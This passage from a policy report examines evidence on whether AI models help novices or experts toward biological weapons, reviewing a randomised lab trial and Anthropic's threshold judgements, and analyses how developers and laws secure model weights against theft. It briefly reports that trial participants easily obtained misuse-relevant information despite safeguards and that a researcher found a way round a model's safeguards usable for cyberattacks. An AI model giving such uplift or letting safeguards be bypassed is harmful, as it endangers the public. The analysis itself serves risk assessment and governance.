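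Even the lower end of that range is a large effect, though its size is hard to interpret. The researchers describe a roughly fourfold improvement on one test as their most extreme case, so 4.16 is probably not the average increase in test scores. It may measure something else, such as odds. The comparison with experts favours the novices, who had ample time, whereas the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

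The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. The novices were therefore not drawing on the models' full abilities, and more practised users might gain more. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards. But participants did all the tasks on a computer, so the study can't show whether any of them could have done the laboratory work.

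### The randomised laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Their trial is the largest public one of its kind; earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, or were short. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

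From June to August 2025, the participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

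The main measure, chosen in advance, was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |
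| Estimated success on a typical task | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). It did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The advantage in the cell task was significant among people who attended regularly. That result deserves less weight because excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, and because the researchers tested several outcomes.

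The estimate in the last row comes from a post-hoc analysis that the researchers added because so few people had finished. They pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which gave an 85.5% probability that AI improves success on a typical task of this kind. The 95% range for the effect runs from a reduction in success to a gain of about 2.6 times. The estimate is for one task under laboratory conditions, not for how much AI raises the chance of a successful attack.

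AI users also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. Someone who reaches a later step may finish if given more time, so counting only completed sequences could understate how much AI helped. But an unfinished virus can't cause harm, and the trial cannot show how many of these people would eventually have succeeded.

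### Does the trial show that AI makes no difference?

The trial was too small to show that, because only nine people completed the core sequence. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates nearly equal, and three more would have put that group ahead, 9.1% to 6.6%. If the internet-only rate was 6.6%, the confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with a true rate for AI users of anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. At the top of that range, AI would be a substantial help.

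Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. At the 6.6% success rate they observed without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required more than 300 people in each group, by a standard approximation.

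The trial's results made very large effects less likely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the outcome. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, expected 30% and 40%, and their forecasts were the furthest from the result.

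Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These estimates are opinions, and they cover accidents as well as attacks, but a small revision is reasonable given how imprecise the trial was.

Even participants who succeeded in the trial would not have built a weapon. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process. In other ways the trial was harder than real life, since participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anybody for help.

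### Was the obstacle bad advice or lack of skill?

How quickly the result goes out of date depends on why the novices failed. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. If the novices failed mainly because they lacked it, a model that gives better written advice might not help them much. If they failed because the models' advice misled them, later models could change the result quickly.

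There is evidence for both explanations. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which is consistent with people needing to see techniques demonstrated. But 55.3% of the internet-only group completed the cell task, which the organisers had expected to be difficult because it depends on practical skill. Many participants struggled instead with assembling DNA, a task where the models frequently recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

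Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the trial participants' conversations with the models and concluded that incorrect advice was common, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. This is good evidence that the trial understates how much current models could help a novice, but it does not show by how much, because nobody tested the better advice in a laboratory.

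Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that officials risk relying too heavily on inexperience for protection. The cell task results support the claim that novices can learn some of these skills quickly. But very few participants in either group, with or without AI, completed the whole sequence, which suggests that novices find it much harder to put the skills together.

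### What did Anthropic conclude about Mythos 5?

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known weapons capable of catastrophic damage, and use them. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

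In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1, although it found this hard to establish with full confidence, and kept the corresponding protections in place. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams trying to develop new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success".

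The case for CB-2 included the crop exercise, the red-teamers' ratings, and Mythos 5's success on technical tests with unpublished data. The model predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than 90% of the 57 skilled people who had attempted the same task. Anthropic gave more weight to two weaknesses. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it carried out plans even after noticing flaws in them. The company also had not tested the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it could not say whether they would work.

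The company reached similar conclusions about later models. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, and in September it made the same judgement about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

These findings don't contradict the laboratory trial, because Hong and colleagues tested novices on known procedures with 2025 models, whereas Anthropic's warning concerns well-resourced groups using a much newer one. An expert can ask precise questions and reject bad answers, so the same model may be more useful to her than to a novice. Chan and colleagues add that a modest improvement could matter more in a group that already has specialists and equipment. Well-resourced groups are also among those best able to steal model weights, so a trial on novices leaves out some of the users who matter most for weight security.

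The evidence about experts, however, comes from weaker study designs. Anthropic relied on small panels and on exercises that ended with a written plan. It was also judging its own product, and has a commercial interest in finding that the product has not crossed a dangerous threshold. Its admission that the decision was close is more credible because it runs against that interest, but outsiders cannot check the decision without the underlying results.

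### Objections to the evaluations

Peppin and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that research on AI and biological risk was immature, often speculative, or limited in its methods and transparency. They thought that anyone claiming AI increases the risk needs a plausible account of how it would do so and a sound way to test that account. They concluded from the evidence available then that language models posed no immediate risk.

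Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues have since partly answered the critics' complaint about methods, at least for novices, by comparing people with and without AI. The results also support the critics' view that test scores are a poor guide to success at physical lab work. Novices with access to o3, which had outscored nearly all the virologists on a written test, completed the core sequence no more often than novices without it. But the critics' conclusion about immediate risk applied to 2024 models, and extending it to 2026 models would require new evidence.

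Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks the net effect of chatbots on current biosecurity risk is relatively limited, according to a September 2026 *New York Times* analysis relayed by the Greek news site enikos.gr. He expects this could change as developers improve models built specifically for biology. Such models may help experts design new organisms, whereas the danger examined in the laboratory trial was that AI would teach novices to follow known methods.

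One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, responded to another misreading, that the trial should replace other evidence. He said the result suggested less risk than most experts had inferred from test scores, but that such trials might underestimate what models can do in the real world. For example, participants may be slow to learn how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can help interpret photographs of an experiment. But heavy users did no better at the cell task than light users, so there is no sign that more use alone would have helped.

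### Why is there no trial of newer models?

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected about 7% of AI users to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. That would be a small improvement, but most of these forecasters had been wrong about the first trial, and models have improved on written tests faster than most forecasters expected.

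The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running, and developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running a trial about every six months and using faster tests in between. If a trial shows more danger than expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it has already released.

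METR limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. Stolen weights do not meet that condition.

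## How have developers and governments set weight security on that evidence?

Developers have tied weight security to biological danger, while most governments have tied it to the size of the developer or model. Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their protections in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. The laws that followed largely let companies choose their own level of security. As of December 2026, no binding US federal rule appears to require developers to protect their weights from theft.

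### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, its Responsible Scaling Policy, required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also set a rule-out standard, which required ASL-3 until Anthropic had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" this threshold.

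Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out the evidence. The company had judged its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold, but it had improved on proxy tasks for weapons work, so Anthropic decided to protect its successor, Opus 4, in advance. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside red-teamers said it was different in kind from any model they had tested. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it was still trying to establish whether the model had crossed the threshold. The randomised laboratory trial of novices did not begin until the following month.

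Anthropic described the decision as a voluntary precaution, but its own rule arguably required it, since the company could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which improved only modestly on the same tests, stayed under the older protections.

The company said it acted early because it wanted the protections to be ready before a model certainly needed them, and because it expected to find faults that only experience would reveal. It also reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

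### Which thieves was ASL-3 meant to stop?

Anthropic aimed the security at sophisticated attackers who do not work for states. Its standard lists who was in and out of scope.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and new methods of attack |
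| Corporate spies | Insiders working for a state |
| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have that access or can request it |
| Broad, untargeted attacks by states | |

Anthropic left out the strongest outside attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons scientists may gain little from a model that helps beginners, but it could pass the stolen weights to a group that would gain more, or lose them to another thief.

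That reasoning doesn't explain why the standard leaves employees with access out of the attackers it covers. An engineer with a grievance may know nothing about biology and still sell the weights to someone who does. RAND's third security level includes insiders, so ASL-3 requires less on this point, though it otherwise covers much the same attackers. The exclusion first appeared in the version of the policy that took effect on 14 May 2025, days before the release of Opus 4. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

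To meet the standard, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. Anyone who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Company devices run only approved software. Changes to sensitive code need additional review. These measures also make it harder for employees with access to steal the weights, though the standard did not require Anthropic to prevent such theft.

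The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because the files are so large, and would hardly slow the theft of a short document. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, copying out one terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, which would give security staff time to notice.

Anthropic called these limits preliminary and thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. It also said it still had to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range its standard had anticipated.

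### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer by itself. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI wrote in the system card, which reports the product's safety tests, that it had no definitive evidence the model could do this, but it rated the model High as a precaution.

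The rating required stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI said it protected its weights with several layers of defence, including access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring. This description is harder to judge than Anthropic's list of attackers, because two companies can both limit outgoing data but differ greatly in which attackers they could stop.

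Two leading developers had acted on nearly the same trigger within two months. Both released their products on schedule with the protections in place, which shows that a rule-out standard was commercially tolerable at this level of security. Their agreement does not independently confirm the danger, since neither company claimed to have shown it.

### What did Anthropic change in February 2026?

Anthropic had promised in its policy to introduce stricter safeguards, including against weight theft, if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. The policy also implied that the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

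Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The table lists the parts that concern weights.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | A strong argument that theft will not make individuals or small teams much more dangerous, probably with precautions against opportunistic theft |
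| Significantly help develop novel weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers | Security probably close to SL4 |

If one of Anthropic's models became able to help with novel weapons rather than known ones, the company would therefore have no firm obligation to protect the weights better. It would have to screen more kinds of use, but screening can't stop someone who has stolen the weights. Before the rewrite, the next level up was an "ASL-4" security standard. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, equate this with SL4, which is meant to resist attackers working for states. They point out that Anthropic had never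 clearly defined its ASL-4 standards.

The company justified this by citing a collective action problem, in which one developer stops to build better safeguards while others carry on, so the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses influence. This argument is strongest against pausing, because a company can improve its security without stopping work, although SL4 would slow its researchers down. The argument has some force for theft, since an attacker who finds one company well defended can target a rival with a comparable model. But that is also a reason for a rule that binds every developer, and Anthropic says it would prefer third parties to govern the whole industry.

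Another justification is that weaker consequences make it easier for Anthropic to be candid about a model's danger. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, explain that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive security or even a pause. However, weaker consequences also mean that such a declaration leads to less protection.

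Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pause, but they became more favourable after studying it. The old commitment let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They thought it better to admit such limits than to keep a promise the company would not carry out. They stressed that Anthropic had kept every protection already in place and had promised to try to match a competitor's more effective measures where the cost was comparable.

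Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that ASL-3 had taken great effort and that standards as high as SL5 were not yet possible. This is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker one for dropping a commitment to something like SL4, one level below.

### What protects the strongest models of 2026?

Anthropic has not treated Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, so its minimum commitment for the model's weights is still ASL-3. The actual protection may be stronger, since the company promises to "maintain or improve" it, but the commitment is no higher than the one it made for Opus 4 a year earlier.

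Anthropic's models have changed more than its commitment on weight security. In 2025 it could justify leaving determined state attackers out of scope by arguing that Opus 4 would not meaningfully help them. That argument is much harder to defend for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought this model could probably speed up expert weapons teams, and such a team might well belong to a state.

The company also redefined its threshold for novel weapons. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support to make a weapon that might do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, bases the CB-2 test on whether a model can substitute for rare experts, of whom there may be only a few hundred. It also lowers the damage threshold to consequences comparable to those of COVID-19.

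Anthropic was already using the substitution test when it assessed Mythos 5 in June. The change could have affected the result, because a model can greatly help an expert team without replacing its most valuable member. But it is uncertain whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the February threshold, which also required a worse catastrophe. The new wording is more precise and may be easier for evaluators to apply. Still, a company that rewrites a threshold while its models are approaching it gives people reason to suspect that it wanted a particular result, even if it had good technical reasons for the change.

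### What do European and state laws require?

Lawmakers in Europe and the American states have mostly avoided the dispute over uplift. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A regulator can check these numbers without deciding whether a chatbot helps anyone grow a virus. However, a smaller model built for biology could be more dangerous but not covered by these rules.

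| Law | Duty on weights | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, broadly on California's model | From 1 January 2027 |
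| Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how a developer can comply with the AI Act, and a developer that does not sign must show compliance in some other way. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from it.

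California requires each large developer to describe its security practices and follow them, but it does not require SL3 or any other security level. The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but it counts the theft of weights as one only if the theft results in death or injury. If a dangerous model's weights were stolen, the company would have no duty under that provision to tell the state until the theft had killed or injured someone, even though an earlier warning might help officials prepare.

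Illinois comes closest to a direct duty. The governor signed the state's act in July 2026, and Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes it as requiring covered developers to actually adopt safeguards for their weights. How much this adds will depend on what regulators and courts consider sufficient.

Williams and Freund note that the voluntary frameworks of Anthropic and 11 other companies were a foundation for the European, Californian and New York rules. This helps explain why the rules rely so heavily on what developers write about themselves. It also means that one developer's weakened commitments can spread, because regulators may judge adequacy by common practice.

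### Is there a binding federal rule?

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with the developers of the most capable models before their wider release. It does not require licensing or advance clearance, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Officials reportedly finished the framework in August but kept it secret. It was still not public in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026), so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

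The government used binding powers once that summer, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, an Amazon researcher had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, but noted that the same weakness affected models that had been on sale for months.

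The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with officials on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. The controls restricted who could use the models, which does not stop a thief from copying the weights from the developer's servers. Reddie observes that the weights of leading American models had stayed in the United States.

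The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Conner also wrote, argues that the voluntary arrangement is now compulsory in practice. Two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released the model widely only after officials approved. This is fair evidence that the government can delay a release, but not that it has a standard for weight security, because nobody outside the arrangement knows whether officials ask about theft.

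The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page that commits the companies to four layers of control:

- monitoring of models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and controls to stop them hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
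- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a board committee that oversees the rest.

None of these is an explicit duty to protect weights. The accord deals with models that break into other people's systems and not with model theft. An auditor could choose to examine weight security, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or testing method.

An earlier federal rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced private models. The government never enforced it, and the Commerce Department formally rescinded it in a rule released on 16 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

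Congress had not filled the gap by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking her FRONTIER Act. Her new version would override state AI laws only where they were less strict than the bill, so states could still demand more.

### Who checks the developers?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must both approve the assessment if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway.

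Outsiders have a smaller role. Anthropic commissions an external review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its main procedures. A full external review of a risk report is required only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the published version omits important information. Crossing the threshold for novel biological weapons would not by itself require a review. The trust can ask for one in cases where it isn't required.

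Outsiders have scrutinised security somewhat more than judgements about how dangerous models are. Before activating ASL-3, Anthropic had outside experts audit the initial security design, and it hires specialists to attempt break-ins. Such tests can expose a failing defence, but they don't measure whether a model is dangerous enough to need a stronger one.

Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". The company sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Anthropic replies that there are no well-established organisations to carry out broader reviews. Williams and Freund answer that promising to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them, and that the company could meanwhile commit to a minimum number of safety staff.

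Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and at least 200 employees see each risk report without redactions. This makes it harder for executives to hide a weak argument. But executives can also propose changes to the policy, and the board may approve them after consulting the trust.

State law limits this freedom only slightly. In California, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer violates its published framework. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties, so a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy need not affect what the state can enforce.

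## How would each standard of evidence judge the same finding?

The NSABB, HHS and Anthropic applied different standards to different evidence, so their decisions alone do not show how much the choice of standard mattered. That effect is easier to see when several standards are applied to one finding. The laboratory trial of novices suits this comparison because its result is uncertain enough for reasonable people to draw opposite conclusions. Hong and colleagues estimated that access to AI models multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

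### How likely is a large effect?

That range implies rough probabilities for effects of different sizes. The calculation below, which does not come from Hong and colleagues, approximates them by treating the estimate as log-normal, meaning the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve.

- The natural logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.30 and 0.96. Their midpoint is 0.33, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.39, slightly below the published 1.42.
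- A 95% range spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 1.26 ÷ 3.92, or 0.32.
- A ratio of 1 means no effect, and its logarithm is 0. That is 1.03 standard deviations below the midpoint, so the chance of any uplift is about 85%.
- The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the midpoint, so the chance that AI at least doubles success is about 13%.

| AI multiplies success on a typical task by more than | Approximate chance |
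|---|---|
| 1 (any uplift) | 85% |
| 1.5 | 41% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 1% |

Hong and colleagues report 85.5% for any uplift, so the approximation works well there. The figure for a doubling is less certain, but centring the curve on 1.42 instead of 1.39 would raise it only to about 14%.

These probabilities come from a post-hoc analysis and concern novices doing single tasks with models from mid-2025. They also do not describe any one AI model, because participants could switch between three companies' products, and Anthropic's models produced only about a quarter of the text. Multiplying the uplift for single tasks does not give the uplift for a whole project. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give 2.9, but the study's estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

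Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of worst-case risk. How much that warning matters depends on the standard of evidence. Every limitation of the trial weakens the case for restriction under a rule-in standard, but weakens the case against restriction under a rule-out standard.

### Five verdicts on one estimate

Three of the five standards below come from government advice or policy on papers and experiments, so they apply to an AI model only by analogy.

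| Standard | When restriction or review follows | Verdict on the estimate | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical significance | A result this strong would arise less than 5% of the time if AI made no difference | No uplift shown, so no restriction | The number |
| NSABB, 2012 | Someone could "directly" misuse the information to pose a "significant and near-term" risk | Probably no restriction | Words without numbers |
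| P3CO, 2017 | An official "reasonably anticipated" the dangerous outcome | Review if any uplift counts; perhaps not if only a doubling counts | Which outcome counts, and how likely it must be |
| US policy, 2026 | Experts expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood" | Review; refusal only if the risk is "substantial" | Mostly words, though 13% is high enough for review |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The company has not shown that the model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold | Secure the weights | Who must prove what, and how far is far enough |

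Only the significance test gives a definite answer. The pooled estimate has no P-value, but its 85% chance of uplift falls short of 95%, the nearest equivalent threshold, and the trial's main measure was far from significant. Reading "not significant" as "safe" is dangerous, because a trial this small had a 27% chance of missing even a tripling of the odds of success on that measure.

The estimate hardly affects the verdict under the NSABB's rule. Most novices failed with or without AI, and the organisers had supplied the laboratory and materials, so someone could reasonably argue that nobody could "directly" misuse the models to cause a disaster soon. Someone else could answer that a thief keeps stolen weights for years and can pass them to more skilled people. Raising the estimate from 1.4 to 1.8 would not settle that argument. The board's members had the same difficulty applying the rule's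 wording to Fouchier's paper.

The estimate matters more under P3CO, but only after someone decides what officials must anticipate. If "reasonably anticipated" means more likely than not, an official should anticipate some uplift (85%) but not a doubling (13%). If it means certain, the official need not anticipate either. GAO had recommended settling on a meaning, and in March 2025 it still listed that recommendation as open. In any case, meeting the HHS test led only to a review.

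"Non-trivial likelihood" is clearer, because officials explained it. North Dakota State University's *USG DURC/PEPP Definitions* page reproduces an explanation written for the 2024 policy, which used almost the same words. An outcome can meet the standard without being the most likely one or more than 50% likely. The example is a flu experiment that should be reviewed because it might make the virus more transmissible, even though it will most likely weaken it. A 13% chance of a doubling surely meets that test, but a 1% chance of a tripling might count as "technically possible, but highly unlikely", which the definition excludes.

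But in the 2026 policy, this phrase leads only to a review. The U.S. Government reserved the ban for a "substantial risk" and did not define that term, so 13% might or might not qualify.

Anthropic's 2025 rule leads to the strictest verdict because it required the company to make the case against stronger protection. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the requirement for a report that "makes an affirmative case" that the threshold is sufficiently far away. The trial partly supports such a case, since very few people with AI completed the core tasks. But a one-in-eight chance that the models double success on each task makes the case hard to complete, and the company would have to secure the weights if it could not do so.

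Anthropic has since moved away from this kind of test. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of third-party notes on one of the company's system cards, describes less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic says the reports it now publishes "quantify risk" across all its deployed models. Numbers would make its judgements easier to check if it also said which numbers would lead it to strengthen security.

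### Why the size of the effect matters as much as the burden of proof

Statistical significance is a predictable standard because it has a numerical threshold, but it tests only whether there is any effect at all. A developer choosing a security level needs to know whether the effect is large enough to matter, and a statistically significant effect may not be.

If a trial about four times as large had produced the same central estimate with half the uncertainty, the range would be about 1.01 to 1.91. The chance of some uplift would rise to 98%, and the chance of a doubling would fall to about 1%. A company that restricts a model once anyone has shown uplift would then have to restrict this one, but a company that restricts a model unless it can rule out a doubling would not. With the smaller trial, only the second company would have to restrict it.

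A rule-in standard is therefore not always the more lenient one. It depends on the threshold, and a company that announces a rule-out standard without saying what it must rule out has left open much of what the standard requires. (Quadrupling the number of participants might not be enough to halve the uncertainty, because the estimate also reflects differences between tasks. The researchers would probably need more kinds of task as well.)

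### What happens when nobody has tested the model?

If a developer finishes a newer model and nobody has run a laboratory trial with it, there is no result to assess under the significance test, so nothing triggers a restriction. The NSABB's rule also favours openness unless someone can make a case for danger. Anthropic's 2025 rule, by contrast, requires the developer to secure the weights because it has not ruled the danger out.

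P3CO and the 2026 policy fall between these positions because they depend on experts' predictions, which do not require a trial of the model. The explanation reproduced by NDSU lets researchers draw on published work about similar experiments. By analogy, an expert could start from the 2025 trial, consider that newer models give better advice, and conclude that substantial uplift is a real possibility. But another official could decline to predict without direct evidence. NIH officials reasoned similarly about the EcoHealth grant when they said that nobody had shown the new bat viruses could infect people.

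A hypothetical calculation shows why the two kinds of standard diverge more when less is known about a model. If a newer model has the same central estimate as the older ones, 1.39, but a standard deviation 50% larger because nobody has tested it, the chance of any uplift falls from 85% to 75%, while the chance of a doubling rises from 13% to 23%. The lack of testing alone therefore weakens the case for restriction under a rule that requires proof of uplift and strengthens it under a rule that requires proof against a doubling.

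The choice of standard also changes what developers gain from testing. Under a rule-in standard, a company that runs no trial, or a very small one, is unlikely to produce the evidence that would restrict it. Under a rule-out standard, a company that wants lighter security has to pay for a trial precise enough to justify it. It would still have a reason to weaken the trial in other ways, such as by choosing participants who make poor use of AI or giving them too little time, so someone outside the company would need to check the design.

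### Two ways to be wrong

Under any standard, a developer may secure a harmless model or fail to secure a dangerous one, but the likelihood of each error differs between standards. Repeating a trial as precise as this one, first with a model that makes no difference and then with one that doubles success, would show how often each standard leads to each error. This comparison assumes that the rule-in standard requires the developer to secure the weights only if there is a 95% chance of some uplift, and that the rule-out standard requires it unless there is a 95% chance that the uplift is less than a doubling.

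| Standard | Secures the harmless model needlessly | Fails to secure the model that doubles success |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-in | 5% | 31% |
| Rule-out | 31% | 5% |

The symmetry comes from using 95% in both standards. With this precision, the rule-in standard requires security when the central estimate is above about 1.70, and the rule-out standard requires it above about 1.18. The two standards give different results for any estimate in between, including the actual estimate of 1.39.

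Needless security costs money and slows researchers down, but a company can remove it later, whereas it cannot retrieve stolen weights. That favours the rule-out standard, but the balance also depends on how many models are dangerous. If 5 models in 100 doubled success and the other 95 made no difference, companies would secure about 25 more harmless models under the rule-out standard than under the rule-in standard, and only one or two more dangerous ones. They would needlessly secure roughly 19 models for each additional dangerous one. The rule-out standard is therefore better if leaving a dangerous model unsecured does, on average, more than 19 times as much harm as securing a harmless one. Someone who expects a theft to cause a pandemic will think this condition is easily met, while someone who thinks theft unlikely, or doubts that thieves could use the model, may not.

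### Can any model pass a rule-out standard?

A common objection to rule-out standards is that nobody can prove a negative, so the restrictions will never end. Kawaoka made a similar complaint in 2014 about critics who wanted zero risk. The objection is correct about a standard that demands certainty, because no trial could reduce the chance of a doubling to zero, and a developer could always find more skilful users to test.

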